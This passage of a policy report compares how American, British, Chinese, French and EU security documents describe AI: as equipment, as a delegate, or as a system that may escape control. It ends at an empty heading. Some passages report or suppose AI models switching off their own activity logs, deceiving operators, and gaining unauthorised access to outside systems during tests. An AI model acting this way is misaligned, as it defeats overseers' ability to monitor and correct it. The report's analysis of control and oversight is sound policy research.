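Control through the chain of command means that people use AI only as their lawful superiors allow. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for a particular set of obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A commander could meet all of these obligations while an AI agent deceived its operators about a supply convoy.

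Strengthening a government's control over its AI supplier can weaken control over the AI itself. Suppose a company discovers that its model has learned to switch off its own activity log, and has a fix ready the same night. The company needs the government's approval before it can change the copies that troops use, which could take an hour or a month. On a classified network, it may also be unable to see whether those copies are misbehaving. The approval rule guards against a company shutting down a system in the middle of a battle, or an enemy stealing the means to do so. But a government that removes the supplier's ability to shut a system down needs a dependable way to do it itself. Nguyen reads the memorandum as requiring this, so that a system would be "severable the moment it goes wrong", though the memorandum's actual wording is looser.

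Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is cautious, partly because they have different kinds of control in mind. Klare sees a more cautious administration, and counts protection against overreliance on contractors among the new restraints. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw emerging capabilities policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change because both presidents kept people accountable. Klare cites rogue behaviour by advanced models as one reason for the administration's shift, but the public text of the memorandum doesn't show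 this.

### Britain's civil and military documents

British officials wrote about this danger earlier than American ones. In the National AI Strategy of 2021, civil departments said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. Ken McCallum is the head of MI5, the domestic security service, which answers to the home secretary rather than the defence secretary. In October 2025 he spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that MI5 and others should be thinking about the problem now.

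The National Security Strategy of June 2025 covers the whole of government. The minister who presented it to Parliament wanted to "embed national security in our artificial intelligence agenda", according to Westminster Brief's *National Security Strategy*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer about the risks of AI, Clark (2025) cites the strategy as part of the government's response. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a government study of slow-building dangers published that July, says the strategy highlighted "serious and novel security risks" from AI. All these phrases could refer to a hostile state's AI as well as to a system that escapes control.

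The study is more specific in its chapter on AI, which covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and a possible arms race. It contains no scenario in which a system escapes control. The closest it comes is a remark that progress may outpace safety measures.

A civil department has an official scenario for loss of control of AI. In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether loss of control would be added to the National Risk Register. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the science department's separate AI risk register already included it.

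The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, in July 2026. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks and mentions AI as something that speeds up cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in which a water company loses control of its systems to hackers. Officials put the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent and the deaths at up to 200. Neither outlet reports a scenario in which AI itself escapes control. The register's format may partly explain this, since each entry needs a likelihood and a casualty estimate, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating either for an AI that escapes control.

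The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) extends furthest into the future, to 2055, and carries a notice that its findings are not official policy. One of its trends is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". People might lose control of AI passively through such dependence, though the trend itself is about reliance on AI, not escape. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that civil foresight staff have also included an AI take-off among five scenarios for 2030.

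On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and people are no longer involved. Burnham also spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which is the older worry that others will use AI to do harm. The Ministry of Defence was not among the publishers of *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), an October announcement of measures by the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a civil department.

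Leaving the subject to civil bodies makes some sense, because the AI Security Institute has people who know how to test models, and dangerous behaviour will probably appear in a company's laboratory before it appears in military use. But someone who tests a model before release can't know what the army will later connect it to. Biden's memorandum left the same gap. The Ministry of Defence's plan to explore assurance tools with the institute could help to close it, if the two also agree on what they are looking for. In a July 2025 report to the British government on preparing for loss-of-control incidents, RAND Europe put a shared definition of loss of control at the top of its recommendations.

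### China, France and the European Union

Chinese civil documents describe the danger more vividly than any American official text. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee on cybersecurity in September 2024, lists the risk that AI might one day gather resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, by China's computer emergency response centre and its partners, dates from September 2025 and makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It also warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, though there the danger comes from people who get this knowledge from AI rather than from the AI itself.

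Neither framework is a military document or binds the Chinese military. The nearest equivalent for weapons is a 2021 paper on military AI that the foreign ministry wrote for the United Nations. It states that people should control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time, which would satisfy a strict reading of controllability, at least as written. In the defence ministry's 2019 white paper, the worry about AI is rivalry with other armies.

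Among European defence ministries, France's has come closest to describing AI as a system that may escape control. In 2021 its ethics committee, which has civilian and military members, advised it on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that could change its own operating rules, particularly those for attacking targets, beyond the limits people had set, and act without any assessment by military command. It recommended that France never use such weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command. For weapons with some autonomy, it wanted only commanders to be able to change the rules.

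The French definition goes further than the American one, which is about who selects the target, because it describes a machine that no longer stays within its limits. But the committee was writing about weapons that somebody might choose to build this way. Its remedy, a ban, works against deliberate designs but would not stop a model that learned to get round its limits without anyone intending it.

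The European Union has addressed loss of control in civil law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study loss of control as a national security threat and name three legal texts that deal with it: the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a Californian law, and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the Department of Energy responsible for testing. The EU code requires a company that sells a model to the public to consider loss of control. The AI Act does not apply to AI made or used only for military purposes, so an army that builds its own model has no such duty in EU law.

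### Nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework that accompanied NSM-25 in October 2024 forbade American agencies from using AI to remove people from such actions. Three weeks later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes this as a renewed commitment to keeping a human in the loop.

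In the Lima statement, the two leaders agreed on what people should not delegate to a machine. The statement does not address whether a machine might act against them. It is also narrower than the 2022 pledge, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and analysis that inform it. A president could make that decision personally and still be responding to an AI system's false alarm.

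Trump's memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". On a plain reading, that includes the October 2024 framework and its nuclear rule, and the public text contains no replacement. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 contains a similar rule, which states that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Unless the classified annex contains a replacement rule, that act is now the main American text on the subject.

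## Whether the documents replaced one description with another

In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25, which contained the clearest American order to test whether an AI model might act on its own. The rescission fits poorly with the common account that planners moved from describing AI as a tool to describing it as an actor.

The evidence could fit three accounts. If the actor description replaced the tool description, recent documents should rarely treat AI as equipment. If planners added the actor description, the tool description should continue alongside it. If they added it and then partly withdrew it, descriptions of AI as an actor should increase for some years and then decrease as later documents cancel earlier ones. AI counts as an actor here when officials describe it as a delegate or as a system that may escape control. A rival's AI weapon still counts as a tool.

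### Counting words

Counting words is the quickest test, and the US defence strategy suits it because the Pentagon has published three in a roughly similar form since 2018. DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) reported more than 20 references to technology in the 2018 strategy, more than 70 in 2022 and one in 2026. By that measure, the Pentagon's interest in technology roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022 and had almost disappeared by 2026.

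The first and last figures can be reproduced. "Technology" and related words appear about 20 times in the eleven pages of the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) and once in the 2026 strategy. The middle figure, 70, is harder to reproduce, because the same words appear only about 30 times in the department's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), even counting the secretary's covering letter. The department issued that strategy in one file with its reviews of nuclear weapons and missile defence, so the higher count probably covers all three.

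| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of strategy | 11 | 23, plus letter | 24, with photographs |
| References to technology, as published | More than 20 | More than 70 | 1 |
| "Technology" and related words in the strategy itself | About 20 | About 30 | 1 |
| "Artificial intelligence" | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The 2018 document uses these words nearly twice a page and the 2022 document a little more than once, so allowing for length, technology was if anything slightly less prominent in 2022. Use of the words fell in 2026 however one counts them.

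The figures for AI are too small to show a trend. Seven mentions in three strategies make an average of 7/3. If officials mentioned AI at that steady rate and only chance varied the total, the probability of a strategy with one mention or none would be

e^(−7/3) × (1 + 7/3) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Officials choose their words, so this is only a rough yardstick, but it is enough to stop anyone from building a theory on a drop from four to one.

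Word counts also don't show how a word is used. A search for "autonomy" and "autonomous" in the 2022 strategy finds four passages, one of which is about the political autonomy of states. In the 2011 drone roadmap, "AI" stood for airspace integration. Counting the phrase "loss of control" would make the 2012 weapons directive look more worried about runaway machines than the 2023 version, although the 2012 text was mostly concerned with an enemy hijacking the weapon. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss the 2022 nuclear review's promise to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's nuclear decisions, because that passage never names AI.

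Word counts show how much space officials gave a subject in public documents, but not what they wrote in classified versions. They are nearly useless for determining whether the documents describe AI as a tool or as an actor.

### The single mention in 2026

The Department of War's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 mentions AI in its introduction, where "adopting new advances in technology, like artificial intelligence (AI)" is one of the steps for rebuilding the arms industry. This plainly describes AI as equipment, which manufacturers are to adopt because the industry can't produce enough. A longer passage on the arms industry near the end doesn't mention AI. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the think tank CNAS, told DefenseScoop that AI appears "for factories, not warfighting".

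The later document no longer describes AI even as a rival's weapon. It stresses the speed, scale and quality of China's military build-up but doesn't mention Chinese AI, and it mentions drones only as threats to defeat. The words "autonomous" and "autonomy" don't appear. In 2022, officials warned that new uses of AI and other technologies could change combat and disrupt American supply lines.

Pettyjohn argues that a defence strategy without technology "cedes the innovation race", because the strategy sets the priorities that steer investment. In her view, the Pentagon is betting that it can out-produce China rather than out-think it. Her argument is weakened by the fact that the Pentagon also sets priorities in other documents, including the AI strategy that Hegseth had signed two weeks earlier. Read alone, the January defence strategy suggests that the Pentagon had lost interest in AI,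 while the AI strategy from the same month suggests that AI was its main concern.

The defence strategy's purpose explains some of this. CSIS calls it a second policy document, much like the president's own security strategy, rather than a guide to implementation. The strategy refers to Trump 47 times, by CSIS's count, and to AI only once, but that single reference is weak evidence about the budget.

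### Thirteen documents compared

Asking who acts in each document, what danger it names and what remedy it orders takes longer than counting, but it addresses the question more directly. The table applies these three questions to thirteen documents from five countries. Nine are American, because the United States publishes more of them, and the selection favours variety over balance. A description in brackets matches only one or two of the three answers.

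| Year | Issuing body | Who acts | Danger | Remedy | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | US Office of the Secretary of Defense, drone roadmap | Crews, using drones | Lost aircrew, jammed links | More drones, secure links | Equipment |
| 2012 | US Department of Defense, weapons directive | A weapon, on a commander's authority | Unintended attacks, hijacking | Testing, senior review | Delegate |
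| 2018 | US Department of Defense, defence strategy | Rival states | A shrinking American lead | Broad investment | Rival's weapon |
| 2019 | Chinese defence ministry, white paper | Other armies | "Technology surprise" | Faster modernisation | Rival's weapon |
| 2021 | French defence ethics committee, opinion | A weapon that changes its own rules | A broken chain of command | A ban, limits on other weapons | Delegate (escape) |
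| 2022 | Japanese cabinet, defence strategy | China, with uncrewed forces | China's growing strength | Stronger Japanese forces | Rival's weapon |
| 2023 | US Department of Defense, revised directive | A weapon, on a commander's authority | Attacks beyond the commander's intent | Senior review, an off-switch | Delegate (escape) |
| 2024 | White House, NSM-25 | Agencies using AI, and models acting alone | Errors, sabotage, malicious behaviour by models | Risk rules, civilian tests | Equipment (escape) |
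| 2025 | US Congress, section 1535 | Commanders using AI, and rivals | Misuse, rivals' AI | A study of guardrails and human override | Equipment, rival's weapon, delegate (escape) |
| January 2026 | US Department of War, AI strategy | Staff using AI, and agents | Moving too slowly | Seven projects, faster buying | Equipment, delegate (rival's weapon) |
| January 2026 | US Department of War, defence strategy | Manufacturers, using AI | A weak arms industry | AI in production | Equipment |
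| June 2026 | White House, NSPM-11 | Troops using AI, and AI under the chain of command | Slow adoption, interference by suppliers | Controllable designs, rules for suppliers | Equipment, delegate (escape) |
| 2026 | UK Ministry of Defence, investment plan | Staff using AI | Adversaries who adopt AI faster | New software and drones | Equipment (rival's weapon) |

All six documents from 2024 onwards describe AI as equipment, so planners haven't stopped doing so. The early American documents don't show a change from equipment to delegate either. Officials described some machines as delegates before they had much to say about AI as equipment by name. In 2012 the Pentagon wrote rules that treated weapons as delegates, six years before it had an AI strategy. The strategy returned to the language of tools, promising to use AI systems "to empower, not replace, those who serve" (Department of Defense,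 2018).

The 2018 defence strategy uses the word "actor" in the sense familiar from international relations. It calls states "the principal actors on the global stage" and adds terrorists, criminal organisations and hackers. It lists international organisations and corporations among the friendly actors, and neither list includes machines.

The later rows contain more descriptions each, which looks like steady addition. Part of that comes from the choice of documents. A memorandum devoted to AI has room for several views of it, while a general defence strategy has room for a sentence. Comparing successive documents of the same type removes most of this problem:

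- *The US defence strategy.* Its authors went from AI as a rival's weapon in 2018, to a mixture of rivalry and equipment in 2022, to equipment alone in 2026. None of the three has a passage that treats AI as an actor.
- *The US weapons directive.* The description of a delegate survived the revision of 2023 almost intact. Officials added a clause about switching off systems that show unintended behaviour, which is why the later version has the bracket.
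- *The White House memoranda on AI.* Between 2024 and 2026 the order for civilian tests of autonomous behaviour disappeared, while the requirement for steerable and controllable systems arrived.

Only two changed their position on control, both in small steps, and the White House made changes in both directions at once.

Another reader might score the brackets differently. Five documents, all from 2021 or later, have "escape" in brackets. If all five counted in full, AI that may escape control would appear in no document before 2021 and in more than half of those since. If none counted, it would appear in no document at all. The claim that planners now see AI as an actor in this stronger sense therefore depends largely on how generously one reads a few clauses. The result for equipment doesn't depend on the brackets.

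### What other researchers have found

*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison closest to this question. Five student fellows at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it for UNIDIR. It contains short case studies of the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India, based on official documents, think-tank papers and press reports. The students did not code or count passages, and they call their conclusions preliminary.

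Their main finding is that worry about global competitiveness has become the chief motive for adopting AI in defence, even in Britain and France, which want to catch up. This report calls that view AI as a rival's weapon. But in their account, officials usually describe AI as a tool when discussing how they expect to use it. Indian planners see it more as a way to combine intelligence and help commanders than as a replacement for soldiers, and senior Indian officers want to test it as rigorously as conventional weapons. French officials stress effectiveness on the battlefield and protecting their own troops. The British strategy focuses on teams of people and machines.

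The students report no warning about loss of control from any of the six governments' defence strategies. The strongest language of that sort is in their own call for UNIDIR to make clear an "urgent threat to human civilization" from unregulated AI, especially AI with authority over weapons. They were therefore looking for such warnings, or at least disposed to notice them, so the fact that they report none is some evidence that the strategies contain none.

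The study by Grantland and colleagues shouldn't be given too much weight. It draws heavily on news reports, particularly for China and India, so it often describes what armed forces are buying rather than what their strategies contain. It also says that Biden and Xi agreed to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, but their agreement concerned nuclear weapons. Except for the United States, the study describes each country at only one point in time, so it can't show whether one description replaced another. For the United States, it compares two administrations and finds that Biden favoured regulation and international leadership, while Trump favours fewer rules, and that competition with China motivates both approaches.

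Scholars have studied civil AI strategies with more careful methods. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach published a close reading of the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but imagined quite different futures for it. Describing AI as inevitable can make it sound like an actor, and "AI will transform warfare" has the same grammar as "the enemy will attack". But such sentences don't describe anyone losing control of a particular machine, and the usual recommendation is to invest.

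A year later Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime analysed 31 national AI strategies. They sorted passages by hand and used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that often appear together. They identified thirteen functions that governments gave themselves, including national security, and grouped them into the roles of development, control and promotion. All three roles appeared in every strategy, with control most prominent in the European Union. Here "control" means governments regulating companies and the uses of AI, so someone searching for the word could mistake a data-protection policy for a fear of losing control of AI.

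*The Very Long Game*, unlike these two studies, is about defence ministries. It found that most of the twenty-five governments it covers hoped to use AI to do their present tasks better, which fits the description of AI as equipment. But like the student study, it compares countries more than it tracks how their documents changed over time.

### Which account fits

The idea that the documents replaced a description of AI as a tool with one of AI as an actor fits the evidence worst. The newest British and American defence plans are still mostly about people using software, and only one of the seven projects in Hegseth's AI strategy comes close to giving AI authority in battle. The emphasis is probably shifting somewhat, even if the old words remain, as the agents in Hegseth's strategy and the Air Force courses in managing them suggest.

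Withdrawal did happen, but only in the United States and mainly in its executive branch. Trump revoked both the 2023 executive order and NSM-25, which had treated a model's own behaviour as a possible danger. American diplomacy moved the same way. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a declaration on responsible military AI that asked for systems that defence staff could audit. In February 2026 the United States declined to sign the joint declaration at an international summit on military AI. According to Grantland and colleagues, 35 of 85 countries signed it.

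The American president's withdrawal is important because of the size of the American armed forces, but it isn't a general retreat. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to study human override, and the White House itself included controllability in the memorandum that replaced NSM-25. Elsewhere, civil texts became more direct, and China's second AI safety framework gave loss of control more prominence than the first.

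The remaining explanation, that the documents added new descriptions of AI to older ones, fits most of the evidence with two corrections. First, delegation appeared early, since American and British officials were already defining it in 2011 and 2012. Second, the idea of AI escaping control came mostly from outside defence ministries. Of the five documents with that description in brackets, two came from the White House, one from Congress and one from an ethics committee giving advice. Only the 2023 directive was a defence ministry's own policy, and there the idea is limited to an off-switch. The fuller warnings are in civil documents, such as the British science department's AI risk register, the Chinese safety frameworks and the European code of practice.

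Defence strategies are a natural place for such a warning because they usually list what could go wrong. The Department of Defense's 2022 National Defense Strategy has a chapter on risk. It warns that a rival might modernise faster than expected, that the department might fail to foresee which technologies would matter, that a new pandemic or climate change could impair operations, and that Congress or the department might not fund the plan. It also mentions "uncontrolled escalation", but this refers to losing control of a nuclear war.

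## What caused the descriptions to change

When the Pentagon published that chapter on risk in October 2022, British civil officials had been writing about "non-aligned" AI for a year. Whatever prompted the civil departments to give this warning did not prompt defence planners in either country to repeat it, though they could have.

Five explanations for the changes have some support: rivalry between states, progress in AI, experience in war, changes of government, and the influence of companies and research bodies. Three tests help to weigh them. A cause has to come before the wording it explains. If officials also used a source's particular words, that source probably influenced them, at least indirectly. And if countries that a cause didn't affect changed their wording in the same way, that cause wasn't necessary for the change.

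| Change in wording | Early official texts | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Planners write rules for AI as a delegate | British doctrine note, 2011; US weapons directive, 2012 | Years of drone flights over Afghanistan and Iraq |
| Planners describe AI as a rival's weapon | US defence and AI strategies, 2018; Chinese white paper, 2019 | AlphaGo's victory, 2016; China's AI plan and Project Maven, 2017 |
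| Civil officials warn that AI may escape control | British AI strategy, 2021; US executive order, 2023; Chinese safety framework, 2024 | GPT-3, 2020; ChatGPT, 2022; GPT-4, 2023 |
| President Trump withdraws American texts containing that warning | January 2025 and June 2026 | A new president |
| The White House asks for controllable AI and restricts suppliers | June 2026 | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, from February; AI models with strong hacking skills, from April |

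Dates can rule a cause out, but they can't establish one, because in this field something important has nearly always just happened.

### Rivalry between states

International rivalry explains well how American documents described AI in 2018. China's State Council had published its AI plan in July 2017, and six months later the Pentagon made competition between states its main concern. Vocabulary also spread between countries. For example, the Japanese cabinet quoted China's slogan about intelligentisation in its 2022 defence strategy.

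The Chinese AI plan may have mattered less than its timing suggests. The Pentagon's 2018 summary mentioned AI only twice, and its criticisms of China included predatory economics and military construction in the South China Sea. American planners probably described AI as a rival's weapon mainly because they had come to see China as a rival, and they would probably have described any promising technology in much the same way.

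Rivalry with China was still shaping American texts in 2026. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the AI Futures Steering Committee and, as Basumallik and colleagues report, suggested that it look at competition with China. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, the practice of repeatedly querying another developer's AI model to build a copy that performs like it. Under the June memorandum, Hegseth and the head of the National Security Agency were to work with companies on protecting their models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

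The January 2026 defence strategy counts against rivalry with China as the explanation, because the Pentagon left Chinese AI out of it although the rivalry had not eased. Rivalry doesn't explain the rules on delegation either. British and American planners wrote those rules in 2011 and 2012 because of what their own machines might soon do, at a time when their forces were fighting the Taliban, who had no AI.

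Chinese civil bodies published one of the fullest official lists of the dangers of losing control of AI. A rival might have kept quiet about these dangers, since admitting them is an argument for slowing down. But Beijing gave up little by publishing the list, because it doesn't bind the Chinese military.

### Progress in AI

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, the research group whose tests Nichols used. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and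 estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in December 2025 and wants its report by the end of January 2027. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow more than tenfold between those dates. Over the four years that usually separate American defence strategies, it would grow about ten-thousandfold. That is a reason to distrust long extrapolations, but also to expect planners' descriptions of AI to go out of date quickly.

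The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the present rate, so it would hardly matter to a planner. A bigger worry, which the analyst couldn't test, is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

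METR also found weaknesses that matter for armed forces. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff thought useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, but a computer can't mark a plan of attack before the battle. A commander's work is therefore closer to the tasks on which models still do badly.

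The timing fits progress in AI as a cause only for the recent texts. In October 2023, when Biden's officials wrote about models evading human control, the best model's time horizon on METR's measure was a few minutes. British officials had written about "non-aligned" AGI two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Agents that worked alone for hours did not yet exist, so both groups were reacting to researchers' forecasts, and perhaps to a general sense that the field was speeding up.

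By 2026 some officials were responding to what the models could do. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration's approach shifted as officials confronted models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can quickly find weaknesses across computer networks. One apparent result was Trump's June order on voluntary 30-day reviews of new models. Trump had earlier scrapped Biden's safety order, so the new order is good evidence that AI capabilities can lead a government to act against its inclinations, though officials were mostly worried about hackers.

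### The laboratory reports of autumn 2026

Evidence about AI systems acting on their own came a few months later. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

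In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and briefed the White House. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

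These reports came too late to explain the White House's request for controllable AI. The request dates from 5 June, and Anthropic published its first account of the incidents on 30 July. One of the four cases happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, so it can't have influenced drafting in the spring. The reports did come before the British minister's statement to Parliament, which drew on such cases, and before Burnham's warning on 30 November about AI that builds better AI. Earlier in November, METR had suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

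On the same day as Burnham's warning, two Pentagon officials circulated a memo on the new Autonomous Warfare Command that described AI as cheap equipment. The contrast deserves little weight, because the memo was about drones, whereas the laboratory cases involved general-purpose models. The steering committee's report in January should be a better test, because Congress told its members to consider human override and they will have had months to read about the incidents.

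The strategist M.L.R. Smith defends the argument that progress in AI is forcing planners to describe it differently. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), Smith argues that earlier technologies changed the means available to a commander, whereas AI can also affect how staff interpret the aim, question their assumptions and think of alternatives. AI would then be more than equipment even if it never fired a weapon. One of Smith's examples is the Maven Smart System, which NATO declared fully operational in August 2026 after about 550 staff had used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. However, NATO described its purpose as improving awareness of the situation and the decision cycle, much as officials usually describe equipment, so the description changed little when the software entered the headquarters.

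Progress in AI fails the third test because it can't explain why American, Chinese and British descriptions diverged. Officials in all three countries could see what the newest models did in 2025. Yet that year Trump revoked the main American text warning that AI might evade human control, while Chinese officials gave loss of control more prominence and British defence planners wrote mostly about buying AI.

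### Experience in war

Armed forces also learn from wars they are not fighting. Japan's defence ministry drew its lesson about the speed of decisions from the war with Iran. In August 2026, on his first trip abroad as prime minister, Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Cole and Wilkinson explain that Britain will train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and help Ukraine with research in return.

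The clearest reported case of an AI weapon killing civilians without a person steering it also comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that attributed the deaths to a fully autonomous Molniya drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

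Almost all the evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones with the same type of computer, but the newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Meduza's summary includes no Russian response. The evidence is still much stronger than in an earlier case in Libya in 2020, where a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that the drones had used that ability or killed anyone while doing so.

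Whether the Molniya was fully autonomous depends on whether its operator chose a specific target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the aircraft towards a particular target. The drone then apparently picked out something to hit, such as propane tanks. Under the American definitions, the drone looks semi-autonomous if the operator selected a particular petrol station and the drone only found the best point on it to hit. If the operator sent it to an area to attack any tank it recognised, the drone selected the target and was autonomous. The missing antenna shows that nobody could correct the drone near the end of its flight, but not how specific its instructions were before launch.

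Until this year, armies in Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Ukraine says Russia began testing more independent drones around Zaporizhzhia in May. Ukraine is testing similar systems in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes such weapons, but some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026).

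The main allegation in Gaza concerns software that suggested people to kill. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. Amnesty International and an independent United Nations commission have accused Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender. Israel denies this.

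The American and Israeli militaries used AI to find and select targets in the Iran war. The claims about the algorithm and the old data in the American strike that hit a school come from press reports. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime, a finding that would be just as important if no computer had been involved.

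War best explains the changes in how planning documents describe AI as equipment. The 2005 drone roadmap included many lessons from Kosovo and Afghanistan, and current British and Japanese plans draw on the wars in Ukraine and Iran. War is a poor explanation for what the documents say about delegating decisions to machines, because British and American officials defined autonomous weapons some fourteen years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The allegations about Gaza also had little visible effect on planning in Washington. They suggest that people can approve a machine's proposals too quickly to check them, yet in January 2026 Hegseth named slowness as the danger. The House draft that would require guidelines for software that recommends targets may be an exception, if Congress passes it.

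### Changes of government

The successive Biden and Trump administrations in the United States described AI differently, although the technology was much the same. For commercial models, Trump replaced Biden's compulsory reporting and civilian tests with voluntary reviews. For AI that agencies use themselves, Biden wanted several layers of review before deployment, while Trump wanted fast purchases from many suppliers and complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy".

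Politics best explains the American withdrawal in January 2025, and probably accounts for much of the wording being dropped when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day he took office, and no new weapon, war or scientific result accounts for the revocation.

But the two governments agreed on more than their language about each other suggests. Small Wars Journal notes that Trump kept the earlier emphasis on human accountability and some strong commitments on civil liberties, though without a dedicated body to enforce them. Both presidents wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and stay ahead of China. They disagreed mainly about who should check a model and how long the armed forces should wait for the result.

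The wording also changed without a change of government. Trump was president both when Hegseth accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in January 2026 and when the White House asked for steerable and controllable AI in June. A Congress run by Trump's party created the steering committee, and the same act required the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving the review of an autonomous weapon.

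A new government was evidently enough to remove a description of AI in Washington, but changes of leadership do not explain what happened in Britain or China. Britain's governing party changed in 2024 and its prime minister in 2026, and defence officials still promised to adopt AI quickly. Xi Jinping has led China throughout, yet Chinese officials went from warning only about other armies in the 2019 defence white paper to warning about AI itself in the civil safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025.

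### Companies and research bodies

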